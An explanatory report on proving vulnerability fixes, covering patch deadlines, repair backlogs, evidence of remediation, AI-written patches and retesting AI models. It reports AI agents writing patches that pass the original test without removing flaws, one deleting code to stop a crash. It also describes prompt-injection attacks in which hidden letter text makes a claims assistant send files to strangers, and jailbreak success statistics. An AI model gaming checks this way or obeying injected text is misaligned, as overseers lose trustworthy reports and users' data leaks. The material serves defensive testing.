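Some of Verizon's data came from Qualys, which sells software for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that Qualys tracked individual copies of catalogued flaws from the day CISA listed them. After 28 days, 35% of the copies were still open in 2025, compared with 27% in 2024. The number of copies rose from 296 million to 527 million over the same period. By these figures, organisations closed about 343 million copies within 28 days in 2025, up from about 216 million in 2024, but still fell further behind.

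Qualys reports a median repair time of nine days, counting each vulnerable copy separately. Verizon reports a median of 43 days, but its figure appears to run until an organisation has patched every copy it found. A company that repairs 95 servers in a week and forgets five could have a short median by Qualys's measure and a very long repair time by Verizon's. Attackers need only one of the forgotten servers, so Verizon's figure is the better guide to whether a flaw is closed.

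CISA forecasts that, under BOD 26-04, one large agency would need to repair 1% of its vulnerabilities within three days, while more than 60% could wait. This estimate shows how the rules would divide the work at an agency that CISA chose, but not whether the agency would finish it on time. In an organisation with 200,000 open cases, 1% would still mean 2,000 urgent repairs.

A better test will be possible after 7 December 2026, when the full table takes effect. Researchers could compare the change in repair times at agencies with the change at similar private organisations, for the same flaws. Using the same flaws would remove much of the difference in publicity and patch quality. Researchers should also count break-ins, since no existing comparison measures whether faster repairs led to fewer of them.

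### The dispute over three days

CISA had given some catalogued flaws three-day deadlines even before BOD 26-04, according to ExecutiveGov's *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Push Federal Agencies Toward Faster Vulnerability Patching*, but most deadlines were much longer, averaging two to three weeks. The directive made three days the rule for the most dangerous combinations, partly because CISA was concerned that AI could speed up attacks.

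Chris Butera of CISA said that CISA had discussed the new deadlines with a few agencies and rejected a 24-hour deadline because it wanted one that was fast but that agencies could meet, according to Federal News Network. He expects agencies to find the time by postponing less important patches.

Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue at CISA, doubts that the hundred-plus agencies can keep up such a pace. He approves of the clearer rules, because nobody outside CISA could previously tell why one flaw had a deadline of a week and another of a day. But according to CyberScoop, he expects three-day deadlines to be frequent, which would undermine the 1% estimate. The number of open cases at one agency is a poor guide to how often new emergencies will arrive.

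Mit Patel, who runs a company that checks security controls, thinks the length of the deadline matters less than whether agencies can find their systems. In comments on longform.social, he predicts that agencies that reliably meet a 14-day deadline will probably meet a three-day one, and the rest will miss both "by the same margin". The second prediction is doubtful, because an agency that needs 16 days would miss the first deadline by two days and the second by 13. But his main point fits Verizon's data, and an agency can't repair a server it has forgotten about, however long the deadline is.

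According to a commentary in SC Media, a 72-hour limit leads to untested patches, outages and exhausted staff. The limit it criticises treats every alert with a high severity score as an emergency. BOD 26-04 is narrower because it doesn't base deadlines on severity scores. Untested patches are a real danger, but the two-day rollout in the earlier example shows that an organisation can do some testing within three days if it has prepared the rollout groups in advance.

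Petrunov makes the opposite complaint, that three days is too long. He cites Action1's own research, which found that attackers used 28.3% of vulnerabilities with public exploits within 24 hours of disclosure. Action1 sells software for fast patching, so it benefits from this conclusion. The figure also excludes vulnerabilities without a public exploit, and it is based on the first attack on anyone, while an organisation's risk depends on when attackers reach its systems. With PHP2Shell, attempts began within minutes, but successful ones took days.

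The speed of attacks matters more for flaws that CISA hasn't yet listed. Former CISA director Jen Easterly argues in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) that operators of widely used, internet-facing products have less and less time to wait for confirmed attacks. Hacktron's experiments support her argument. The leading AI models adapted the PHP exploit to a new target within hours, although the open models Hacktron tried could not.

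Some organisations already repair flaws before CISA adds them to the catalogue. In Qualys' data, they repaired 63.7 million instances this early in 2025, 30% more than in 2024. But the total grew faster, so the share repaired early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

Three days is a defensible limit for a small number of flaws on exposed systems, if agencies treat the third day as the last acceptable one. A 24-hour limit for patching would leave almost no time for a staged rollout. Agencies can take a simpler step in the first few hours, such as blocking outside access to the vulnerable page, and use the remaining time to install the patch properly.

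### Limited repair capacity

A shorter deadline changes the order in which people do their work but doesn't give them more hours. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study what happens when AI finds vulnerabilities faster than an organisation can repair them.

The backlog stays under control if the average number of new findings in a period, a, is smaller than the maximum number the organisation can repair in that period, μ, and keeps growing if a is larger.

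For example, a team that receives 40 findings a week and can repair 50 can cope with an increase of up to 25%. If new AI tools double the findings to 80, the backlog grows by 30 a week and reaches 300 after ten weeks. A new finding at the end of the queue then has to wait six weeks. The team can't repair every finding within three days, even if an order requires it. It can still meet that deadline for four urgent findings a week if it recognises them and moves them to the front.

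In the model, sorting also becomes less accurate as the workload grows. Once findings arrive faster than staff can assess them, some dangerous flaws are queued behind harmless ones. Deadlines based on a few clear questions could help because staff would spend less time judging each case.

In the model, a system is at risk from the day a reliable exploit exists until the day the organisation repairs it. If an exploit takes ten days to develop and the repair takes 14, the system is exposed for four days. If AI helps attackers cut the development time to five days, the exposure rises to nine, even though the organisation works as fast as before.

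Faghani then simulated a network of 260 invented systems, some linked to many others, with AI finding vulnerabilities eight times as fast as before. He compared doubling repair capacity with segmentation, which divides a network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest. In the simulation, segmentation weakened the links between systems by 60%.

| Change | Remaining backlog | Risk score |
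|---|---|---|
| Double the repair capacity | 0.330 | 0.657 |
| Segmentation | 0.883 | 0.828 |
| Both | 0.343 | 0.623 |

Lower numbers are better. The risk score measures how much of the network attackers have compromised, with more weight for important systems. Doubling repair capacity reduced both the backlog and the risk more than segmentation did. According to the paper's abstract, segmentation can work better than faster repairs in networks of this kind. The results for this case don't support that claim, but they do support the recommendation to use both.

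All of these numbers come from invented data, so they can't predict how many real systems attackers would compromise. The model is mainly useful for explaining why organisations can repair more flaws every year and still fall behind, as they did in Qualys' data. It also suggests that short deadlines work only if somebody reduces the other work, because shortening every deadline at once would only change the order of repairs. BOD 26-04 tries to reduce that work by letting agencies defer low-risk repairs.

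The people who write patches are also short of capacity. The Center for Internet Security links the closure of bug bounty programmes, including the one for the widely used tool cURL, to maintainers receiving more reports than they could handle. A deadline for operators can't help if the maintainer hasn't had time to write the patch.

### Exceptions

Some operators can't meet a deadline even with enough staff. Many of the servers that Censys found were running PHP 7.4, which received its last update four years ago, so their owners had no patch to install. They had to move their applications to a newer version of PHP, which can require changes to the code. Others ran PHP inside an appliance and depended on its maker for a fix.

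An exception gives such a system more time, but it should require an interim control to protect the system until it is repaired. We can use the formula to estimate how long the exception can reasonably last. If a control stops 80% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, it reduces r from 0.02 to 0.004, so the system takes about five times as long to reach the same level of risk, for example 15 days instead of three. In practice the exception should be shorter, because attackers may learn to get around the control.

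Suppose a town council's booking website runs on PHP 7.4 and its supplier needs six weeks to rebuild it. The record of the exception could look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| System and owner | Booking website; head of digital services |
| Reason for the delay | No patch for PHP 7.4; the supplier is moving the site to PHP 8.4 |
| Interim control | Only addresses on the council's network can reach the site; residents book by telephone |
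| Check on the control | A weekly connection attempt from outside, which must fail |
| Expiry | After 14 days |
| At expiry | Staff switch the site off unless the council's chief executive renews the exception |

Without an expiry date, a temporary measure can easily become permanent. The website might then still be running on PHP 7.4 after the supplier had abandoned the project and everybody had forgotten why the site was blocked. With the automatic shutdown, the owner has to ask for more time, and a more senior person has to accept the risk.

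The council could have kept the site open to everyone behind a web application firewall, which filters requests before they reach the server. CISA recommended such a firewall for PHP2Shell, but only as possible partial protection. Even if the firewall stopped 80% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, at r = 0.02 the site would have about a 15% chance of a break-in over six weeks. Restricting access is safer, although the site remains vulnerable to an intruder already on the council's network.

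Qualys' *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA* (2026) lists isolation and mitigation among the actions that BOD 26-04 accepts as remediation. But an isolated server becomes vulnerable again when somebody reconnects it, so the operator should keep the case open under the exception until the flaw is gone.

PHP's own developers used a similar approach for a less dangerous flaw, CVE-2026-115560, which affects only servers with unusual settings. They disclosed it on 23 October and told the owners of those servers to turn off a feature that tracks file uploads. The patch followed in the regular release on 19 November. The owners could apply the workaround immediately and had a reasonable idea of when they would no longer need it. Waiting for the regular release also spared everyone else another emergency update two days after the first.

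If no control is good enough, the remaining option is to take the system offline. CISA, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and CERT-EU (the cybersecurity service for EU institutions) recommended this for PHP servers that operators couldn't update immediately. Some European governments and universities had already shut down their websites because they expected attacks. Several Australian government bodies took theirs down while they installed the patch, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*.

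Taking a system offline nearly eliminates the risk of a new attack through the internet, but it can harm people who then can't renew a prescription or apply for a benefit. The operator should decide in advance which services can stop and for how long, and arrange a substitute such as a telephone line for the others. The system also needs forensic triage before the operator reconnects it.

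## What proves that a software fix is in place?

An operator that has installed a patch by the deadline still has to show that it worked. Aviation relies on a licensed mechanic's signature, but the people who repair servers need no licence, and when they report a system as "patched" they may mean any of four things:

1. Somebody installed the update.
2. The running program uses the updated code.
3. The flaw is gone.
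4. No intruder remains from before the repair.

Any of these claims can be true while the ones after it are false, so the operator needs evidence for each.

### Installing the right update

In September 2025 attackers were using two flaws to break into Cisco firewalls, which control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. CISA responded on 25 September with an emergency directive, *ED 25-03* (2025). According to SecurityWeek, federal agencies had until 2 October to send CISA an inventory of their devices and a report of the actions they had taken on them.

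When CISA analysed the reports, it found devices that agencies had marked as patched but had updated only to a version that was still vulnerable. Help Net Security's *“Patched” but still exposed* quotes CISA's statement that it was tracking attacks on those versions inside federal agencies. On 12 November, almost seven weeks after the directive, CISA confirmed in *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* (2025) that the problem was wider, and that multiple organisations had believed they were up to date but had not updated to the minimum safe version.

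The mistake is easy to make because Cisco maintains several lines of the same software and fixes each one separately. In Cisco's 2026 list for a related problem, version 9.16.4.92 had the fix, but the newer 9.22 line lacked it until 9.22.3.5. A device with a higher version number can therefore be the less secure one. Some agencies also couldn't find the latest version for their devices, so CISA published a list of minimum versions.

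CISA probably caught the error only because the agencies had reported version numbers along with the word "patched". It would have missed the error if the form had offered only a single box to tick.

### Running the updated code

A program loads its code into memory when it starts. On Linux, an update can replace the files on disk while the old code keeps running. For example, a Python inference server keeps using a library it loaded last month until somebody restarts the server. Before the restart, a disk scan shows the new version even though an attacker can still reach the old one.

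AI software often runs in containers, each started from a stored image. Downloading a corrected image does not change containers already running from the old one. The operator has to replace them, and a large service may have many.

Suppose a chatbot runs in eight containers behind one web address, and an update failed to replace one of them with a repaired version. If the service spreads requests evenly at random, a test sent to the shared address has a seven in eight chance of reaching a repaired container. Even 20 tests would all miss the old one about 7% of the time. The operator should test each container directly.

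The simplest evidence that the fix is running is each process's start time, which must be later than the installation. The operator can also record the hash of the image each container runs from. The operator should save any evidence needed for forensic triage before restarting anything.

### Removing the flaw

N-central is a program that IT companies use to manage their customers' computers remotely. One of its flaws, CVE-2026-18556, let a stranger take over an administrator's account. The maker, N-able, fixed it in version 2026.2.

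On 31 July 2026, N-able noticed an unusual number of licensing errors among customers who run their own N-central servers, and found that attackers had taken control of some of those servers. Two days later, its engineers discovered that the earlier fix had left open a second route to the same weakness, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers exploit N-able N-central flaw to reach managed endpoints (CVE-2026-18577)* (2026). NVD's *CVE-2026-18577 Detail* attributes the new flaw to an incomplete patch.

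N-able quickly changed its instructions to customers. It first told them to upgrade to 2026.3. The Hacker News' *N-able Says Attackers Take Over N-central Servers After Initial Fix Proves Incomplete* (2026) reports that on 2 August N-able released build 2026.3.1.7, the first it considered unaffected. N-able then released build 2026.3.1.10 and required it even for customers who had already installed 2026.3.1.7. Help Net Security's *N-able ships second N-central hotfix as attackers keep exploiting CVE-2026-18577* (2026) notes that N-able did not say whether attackers had bypassed the first hotfix.

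It isn't clear how much harm the incomplete fix caused. The compromised servers N-able initially found were running 2026.1 or earlier, so they lacked even the first fix. But CISA listed both flaws in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue.

A scanner that checked only for CVE-2026-18556 would have passed a server running 2026.2, although that server was vulnerable to CVE-2026-18577. The inventory also had to record the full build number. NVD lists versions "through 2026.3.1" as affected, and the corrected build, 2026.3.1.7, begins with the same three numbers.

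N-central needed another emergency repair in November, when the researcher Sean Bales published 33 alleged flaws with working exploit code. N-able's next hotfix addressed seven CVEs and temporarily switched off the remote control feature. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *N-able Rushes Out N-central Fixes After 33 Zero-Days Go Public*, neither the release notes nor N-able's statement explained which of the 33 flaws the seven CVEs covered. A customer who installed the hotfix could therefore close the seven CVEs but had no basis for closing the other reported flaws.

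### Finding what the intruder left behind

In April 2026, CISA (2026) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described FIRESTARTER, a backdoor (a hidden way back into a system) on the Cisco firewalls that survives both updates and ordinary restarts. Attackers had planted it on a US agency's firewall before the directive of September 2025. The Record reports that they used it in March 2026 to return without exploiting the original flaws. By then the agency could have installed the right version, restarted the device and passed every test for the two flaws.

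Cisco recommends erasing an infected device and reinstalling everything, then replacing all its passwords, certificates and keys. Restarting the device by command leaves the backdoor in place. Unplugging the device removes the backdoor, but Cisco advises against relying on this because sudden power loss can corrupt the disk.

Cisco also gave its customers a quick command to check for a process called `lina_cs`. The check can miss a compromised device, because attackers can rename the process, and it can flag a healthy one, because on some devices a legitimate process with the same name gets stuck and stays visible.

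FedRAMP (2026) required cloud providers to first search their devices for signs of a break-in. Providers that found none still had to install the updates by 24 April and physically unplug every affected device by 29 April, even though unplugging carried some risk of disk damage on devices that looked healthy. Accepting that risk was reasonable, because a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a device is clean when the attacker has tried to hide.

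In the N-able attacks, the evidence was often on machines other than the N-central server. The attackers used N-central's remote control feature to reach the computers it managed, where they installed tunnels through Cloudflare, a legitimate internet service. Upgrading the server didn't remove these tunnels, which restarted after every reboot and kept working after the attackers had lost access to the server. The security company Huntress traced one compromised server to computers in nine organisations, so closing that case meant searching in all nine.

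LiteLLM, the library in which attackers hid malicious code in March 2026, can also run as a gateway that carries all of a company's requests to model providers. The gateway holds the company's keys for those providers, and malicious code running inside it can read them. Installing a clean version removes the code, but stolen keys still work, as with Langflow.

The operator therefore has to cancel and replace every provider's key, and possibly the keys that LiteLLM issues to staff and applications. The operator should install the clean version before creating new keys, since the malicious code could otherwise steal those too. To prove that an old key no longer works, the operator can send a request with it and record that the provider refuses it. The provider's usage records may also show whether a stranger used the key before it was cancelled.

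### What each kind of evidence can miss

The table ranks the common kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's statement | Somebody believes that the work is complete | Anything the manager didn't check |
| Closed ticket | Somebody recorded the work as finished | A failed installation, the wrong version, a machine that was never on the ticket |
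| Reported version number | The program or inventory gives the expected number | An error in the advisory, old code in memory, a false answer from a compromised machine |
| Authenticated scan, in which a scanner logs in to the machine | The software and settings on the disk | Old code in memory, components hidden inside other products, an incomplete patch |
| File hash or signed attestation from the running system | Exactly which software is there | Flaws in that software, changes after the measurement |
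| Safe test of the flaw | One attack fails on this system | Other routes to the same flaw, an intruder who is already inside |
| Independent check | Somebody else got the same result | Whatever the checker's method can't detect |

The ranking is only a guide, because the kinds of evidence support different claims. A hash can prove that a container is running the new image, which a test of the flaw can't do. The test can show that the new image is still vulnerable, as it did for Langflow 1.8.2. Neither can prove that an intruder has gone. An independent check is limited by what the checker examines, so an auditor who reads only closed tickets learns little more than the tickets contain.

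A hash is also less reliable if the suspect machine calculates it. Ivanti, which makes remote-access devices for office networks, supplies an integrity checker that compares the hashes of a device's files with a list of expected values. In February 2024 CISA and its partner agencies warned that attackers had avoided detection by the checker. In January 2025 Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, described malware that recalculated the hashes of files it had altered and put the new values in the list, so the altered files passed. Other malware in the same campaign blocked updates while showing a fake progress bar, so an administrator could have closed the ticket believing the update had been installed.

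Signed attestation is harder to fake. When the computer starts, a separate security chip records hashes of the software as it loads, then signs them with a key that the software can't read. Another computer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the approved ones. This proves what the computer loaded at startup, but a program can still go wrong afterwards, and the approved software may itself contain the flaw.

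Investigators can also examine data from a suspect device on a separate system. The April 2026 update to the Cisco directive told agencies to upload core dumps, which are copies of a device's memory, to a CISA site for analysis, according to SecurityWeek. An attacker who controls the device can't control CISA's analysis tools, though they might still tamper with the copy.

A safe test imitates the attack without doing harm. For a flaw that lets strangers run commands, the tester might try to make the server add two random numbers and check whether the answer comes back. The tester should first try this on an unpatched copy. If no answer comes back from that copy, the test is broken, and getting no answer from the live server doesn't show that the fix is in place.

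Customers can't always write such a test. N-able published neither the address of the vulnerable endpoint nor the requests that exploit it. Withholding these details made attackers' work harder, but it left customers in August with little more than a build number as evidence that the fix was in place. A vendor could instead give customers a ready-made test that doesn't reveal how the exploit works, although attackers might work that out from the test.

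### Patches written by AI

AI agents can now write patches, which could help maintainers who receive more reports than they can handle. But many of these patches stop the reported attack without removing the flaw.

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 flaws from 32 open-source C or C++ projects. Each agent received the project's code, an input that made the program crash, and a report of where the crash happened. It could edit the code and run the program but couldn't search the web. Because models may remember published patches, the researchers moved old flaws into newer versions of the projects and rewrote the code around them.

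The researchers then tested each patch in two ways. The first was a security test, which used many other inputs that triggered the same flaw. The second checked that the program still handled harmless inputs correctly. For this, they compared its output with that of a version they had repaired themselves and ran the project's own tests. A patch had to pass both the security and the correctness test to count as a solution.

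| Agent | Stops the original crash | Passes the security test | Passes both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

The most common mistake was adding a check where the program crashed. In one case, Codex enlarged a list just before it overflowed, but other inputs could carry the same bad values to different lists. Another agent, Buttercup, stopped a crash in a network analysis tool by deleting the block of code that read details of encrypted connections. An operator who repeated only the original attack would have accepted both patches.

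Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task only increased the best agent's result from 59.2% to 61.5%, and 67 of the tasks were solved by none of the 11 agents. These results may slightly overstate the agents' success. Shen and colleagues reviewed patches by hand and found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that had passed both tests still left part of the underlying flaw in place. Excluding those patches would reduce Codex's score to about 55%.

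The figures don't apply to every repair, though. The researchers deliberately chose flaws whose cause lies away from the place where the program crashes, which makes them harder than average to fix. All of them were in C or C++, while much of the software around AI models, including Langflow and LiteLLM, is in Python. The study also didn't give the same tasks to human programmers. A company's official patch can block one route of attack and leave another open, as N-able's first fix did.

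*Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) tested four Claude models on 26 short Python programming tasks. A model wrote a program, and two scanners, CodeQL and Bandit, searched it for known patterns of insecure code. The same model also reviewed the program in a separate step, then used that review to try to repair it. The scanners then searched the program again. In half of the runs, the model also received the first scan's results before making the repair.

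On average, the repairs reduced the number of findings by 42% without the scan results and by 57% with them. But between 15% and 22% of repairs, depending on the model and the method, introduced at least one new type of finding. Across all runs, 394 of 2,080 repairs (about 19%) did so.

Attackers can't necessarily exploit what a scanner flags, so the share of repairs that created a real danger could be much lower. The scanners also miss many errors, such as a faulty login. Surikov didn't test whether the repaired programs still worked, so a model could have improved its score by deleting a useful function. The 57% figure is also weaker evidence because the model was given findings from the same scanners that later checked its repairs.

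For a patch written by AI, the operator should therefore try several variations of the attack, check that ordinary requests still work, and compare scans from before and after the repair. Comparison with a known good repair caught many of the bad patches in *PATCHBENCH*, but an operator may not have one. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program's output with that of the vulnerable version. This is weaker evidence, since a correct patch sometimes has to change the output.

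### A closure record for one AI system

FedRAMP's April 2026 notice gives a rough model for recording evidence of a fix. Every cloud provider had to submit a form by a fixed date, even if it had no affected devices, so FedRAMP could tell those providers from ones that had not replied. Providers with affected devices also had to upload supplementary information and notify their government customers. However, FedRAMP recommended only that this information include the types of device, a summary of the work and its results, and anything else useful. A provider with 50 firewalls could follow that recommendation without accounting for each one.

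A better record covers one flaw in one system. The insurance company from the earlier example might fill in this one for its customer chatbot, which was running Langflow 1.8.2 when the company checked it for CVE-2026-33017.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Flaw and deadline | CVE-2026-33017; internal deadline of 30 April 2026 |
| System and owner | Customer chatbot; head of customer service |
| Copies | Two containers, each with its own entry |
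| State before the repair | Langflow 1.8.2, open to the internet |
| Change | Upgrade to 1.9.0 on 28 April; remediation |
| Running software | Both containers started after the upgrade; hash of their image |
| Test of the flaw | A harmless test flow ran on a copy of the old version; both new containers refused it |
| Side effects | Normal answers to 40 stored customer questions; no new scanner findings |
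| Search for intruders | No signs in the logs from 17 March to 28 April; no earlier logs exist |
| Keys | New keys for the model provider and customer database; both services refuse the old ones |
| People | Name of the engineer who did the upgrade; name of the colleague who repeated the tests |
| Evidence | Scan results, test output and logs, in storage that the chatbot can't change |
| Reopen if | The advisory changes, somebody restores an old image, or a new attack reaches the same code |

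The record has separate entries for the four claims, so good evidence for one can't hide missing evidence for another. The company also records that it can't check whether anyone broke in before 17 March, the day of the advisory. It might accept that gap for a chatbot that only answers general questions, but rebuild the server from scratch if the chatbot can read medical claims.

Software can fill in most of these fields, such as start times, hashes and scan results. A person still has to judge whether the search for intruders was thorough enough. Someone other than the person who did the upgrade should repeat the tests, because a person who misread the version number once may well misread it again.

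The last field became useful in July 2026, when an attacker could use Langflow's automatic login to reach code that an earlier patch had protected. A company with such records could find every server that had received the patch and check whether automatic login was on.

### Why a sample isn't enough

A company with hundreds of systems may prefer to check a few and assume the rest are the same. Suppose it has 400 installations of an agent framework, and an auditor picks 59 at random and finds all of them repaired. If 5% of a very large fleet were unrepaired, the chance of picking 59 repaired installations in a row would be 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. The auditor can therefore claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% are unrepaired.

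In a fleet of 400, "fewer than 5%" can still mean up to 19 unrepaired systems. An exact calculation lowers the maximum to 18, because the auditor has already checked about a seventh of the fleet. The next table uses the exact method to show how slowly the number falls.

| Systems checked out of 400, all repaired | Unrepaired systems that could remain, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 59 | Up to 18 |
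| 200 | Up to 4 |
| 300 | Up to 2 |
| 380 | None |

An attacker needs only one of the 18. To be 95% sure of finding a single unrepaired system, the auditor would have to check 380 of the 400, so it makes sense to check them all. Closure therefore needs a record for every system.

The calculation also assumes that the check never passes an unrepaired system. If the check detects only 80% of unrepaired systems, 59 good results support a limit of about 6% instead of 5%. The auditor can sample only systems on the company's list, so a sample of any size will miss a server that the company has forgotten.

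Sampling is more useful for testing the records. Once each of the 400 systems has a record, the auditor can choose 59 at random and repeat the checks on the machines. If one record is wrong, the upper limit on the share of wrong records rises from 5% to almost 8%, but the cause of the error matters more than the percentage. A mistyped hash probably affects only one record, but a script that recorded "repaired" before the containers had restarted could have made the same error in all 400, and the company would have to check every system again.

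## What proves that a change to a model has removed a flaw?

An operator can prove that a server runs corrected software by comparing hashes and start times, but for a model these checks prove only which weights are in use. Nobody can tell from the weights alone whether the model will follow a hostile instruction, so the operator has to attack the model and measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed.

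### Why a version number doesn't settle the matter

The name of a hosted model may not identify its weights, because a provider can release a new version under the same name (*Stochastic CHAOS*, 2026). OpenAI supplies a "system fingerprint" to help customers notice such changes, but the fingerprint changes frequently, according to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025). The guidelines recommend recording the model version, the settings and the date of every test.

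A model can also answer the same prompt differently each time. It normally chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Answers can vary even at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness. *The Great Pretender* (2026) tested two commercial models at this setting, sending each prompt ten times. The answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes one reason for such variation. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change how it adds up numbers. The resulting rounding differences can change which word the model chooses.

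Most such differences are harmless, but a model that refuses a request nine times may comply on the tenth. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment with 100 attempts at each of 50 harmful goals, using no special attack wording. At least one attempt succeeded for about 42% of the goals. The author judged success informally, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

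A fix may also work only for the reported wording. Developers often train a model to resist examples of known attacks. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) warn in *GPT-Red*, a paper from OpenAI, that models can quickly learn to resist the patterns in those examples but remain vulnerable to different attacks.

### How many clean trials are enough?

If an attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. A tester who sees no successes in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the attack's success rate is below this limit. After 300 trials with no successes, the limit is about 1%.

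But an attacker may try many times. With k independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table shows the highest success rate that each number of clean trials does not rule out, and an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once at that rate.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of a break-in with 100 tries | Chance with 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
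| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A single success in 300 trials would raise the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%. The tester should therefore report the number of successes and trials, not just a percentage.

Many published test sets are too small to rule out rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts. A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a 59% chance of passing all 520. To keep that chance below 5%, a tester needs about 3,000 prompts. If failures happen once in 100 attempts, 299 are enough.

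Comparing the failure rates of two versions takes more testing than setting a limit on the rate for one. By Kaur's calculation, a tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% needs about 3,700 prompts for each version. A before-and-after test is most convincing when the flaw was easy to trigger before the change.

### Why one prompt says little about others

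These formulas assume independent trials. Running the same hostile e-mail 300 times gives a good estimate of how often that e-mail works, but very little information about a differently worded one. Testing 300 different e-mails once each is better, unless they all come from the same few templates.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group of similar prompts and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For 30 e-mails run ten times each, with ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 300 trials count as about 158 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.9%. With ρ = 1, they count as only 30, and the limit is 9.5%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the groups for formal reports.

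The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, tested attacks on five tasks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, and that the average rose to 80% after 25 attempts at each task. If every task had had a 57% success rate, at least one of 25 independent attempts would almost always have succeeded, so the 80% figure suggests that some tasks were much harder to attack than others. CAISI recommends reporting results for each task separately, partly because sending a harmless e-mail does far less damage than running a malicious program.

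Tests run before and after a fix also have to allow the same number of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that if one success among several tries counts as a successful attack, anybody can raise the attack success rate by trying more often. A developer could make a fix look more effective than it is by allowing ten tries against the old version and one against the new.

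Even a large and varied test measures only the average rate over the tester's prompts, whereas an attacker looks for the one prompt that works. Whatever formula is used, clean results can't establish anything for certain about different prompts unless there is some reason to think that the model treats them alike.

### A retest in six steps

1. Reproduce the flaw on the old version, as when testing a software patch.
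2. Run the same attacks on the new version, with the same settings and number of tries.
3. Add variants that the people who made the fix have not seen.
4. Let skilled testers study the fixed system and change their attacks in response.
5. Check that the system still does its ordinary work and that old flaws have not returned.
6. Repeat the test in each deployment, because prompts, tools and further training differ.

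The old version serves as what Kaur calls a positive control, a model known to have the problem. A test also needs to give different results on flawed and sound models. Suppose a testing campaign succeeds against 90% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones. If it fails against a model, the odds that the model is flawed fall by a factor of nine. If the campaign succeeded against 85% of sound models instead of 10%, a failure would lower those odds by a factor of only 1.5.

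Trials need to be counted differently when testers adapt their attempts. Kaur counts 100 attempts by one expert, each based on the last, as one independent trial. A second trial requires another tester, or at least a fresh start without notes from the first trial.

The fifth step matters because retraining changes more than the behavior it targets. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the score for avoiding prohibited gore on deliberately difficult cases fell from 0.800 for GPT-5.5 to 0.708 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Changes in rarer failures take far more data to detect. OpenAI looked for them by having the new model regenerate the last answer in past ChatGPT conversations. This predicted an increase in prohibited sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07%, a change too small for a few hundred test prompts to reveal.

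### A worked example

Suppose an insurance company's claims assistant reads customers' letters and can e-mail documents. Text hidden in a letter can make the assistant send a claim file to a stranger. The model's provider releases a retrained version, and the company tests it with invented files. The company then adds a rule, enforced by ordinary software, that the assistant can send documents only to the address in the customer's record.

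The first four rows show how many attacks got a file out. For the last column, the company wrote a new set of unseen letters, because it had added the rule in response to results from the first set.

| Test | Old model | New model | New model with address rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported letter, 100 runs | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 known attack letters | 171 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 unseen attack letters | 165 | 9 | 0 |
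| 10 adaptive campaigns, up to 150 tries each | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 200 ordinary letters, number handled correctly | 186 | 181 | 179 |
| 12 earlier flaws, number that work again | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A company that stopped testing after the second row would have closed the case with an apparent attack success rate below 1%. The unseen letters worked 3% of the time, and the true rate for such letters could be about 5%. Testers who could adapt succeeded in four out of ten campaigns.

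With the address rule, every attack failed. But ten clean campaigns are only ten trials, so the success rate for the next campaign could still be as high as 26%. Counting them as 1,500 separate attempts would wrongly lower that limit to 0.2%. The company has better evidence in this case, because it can inspect the rule's code and test it like any other software. The model itself still tried to send a file to a stranger in eight of the 300 new cases, so the company should list the rule as a mitigation in the closure record.

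The small drop in correctly handled letters could be due to chance. The earlier flaw that returned is a separate problem, and the company should open a new case for it.

A subsidiary uses the same new model, but has trained it further on its own letters and has no address rule. In the subsidiary's system, 24 of 300 unseen letters succeed. The subsidiary can't use the parent company's results to close its own case, even though both systems report the same base model.

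### Fixed tests and testers who adapt

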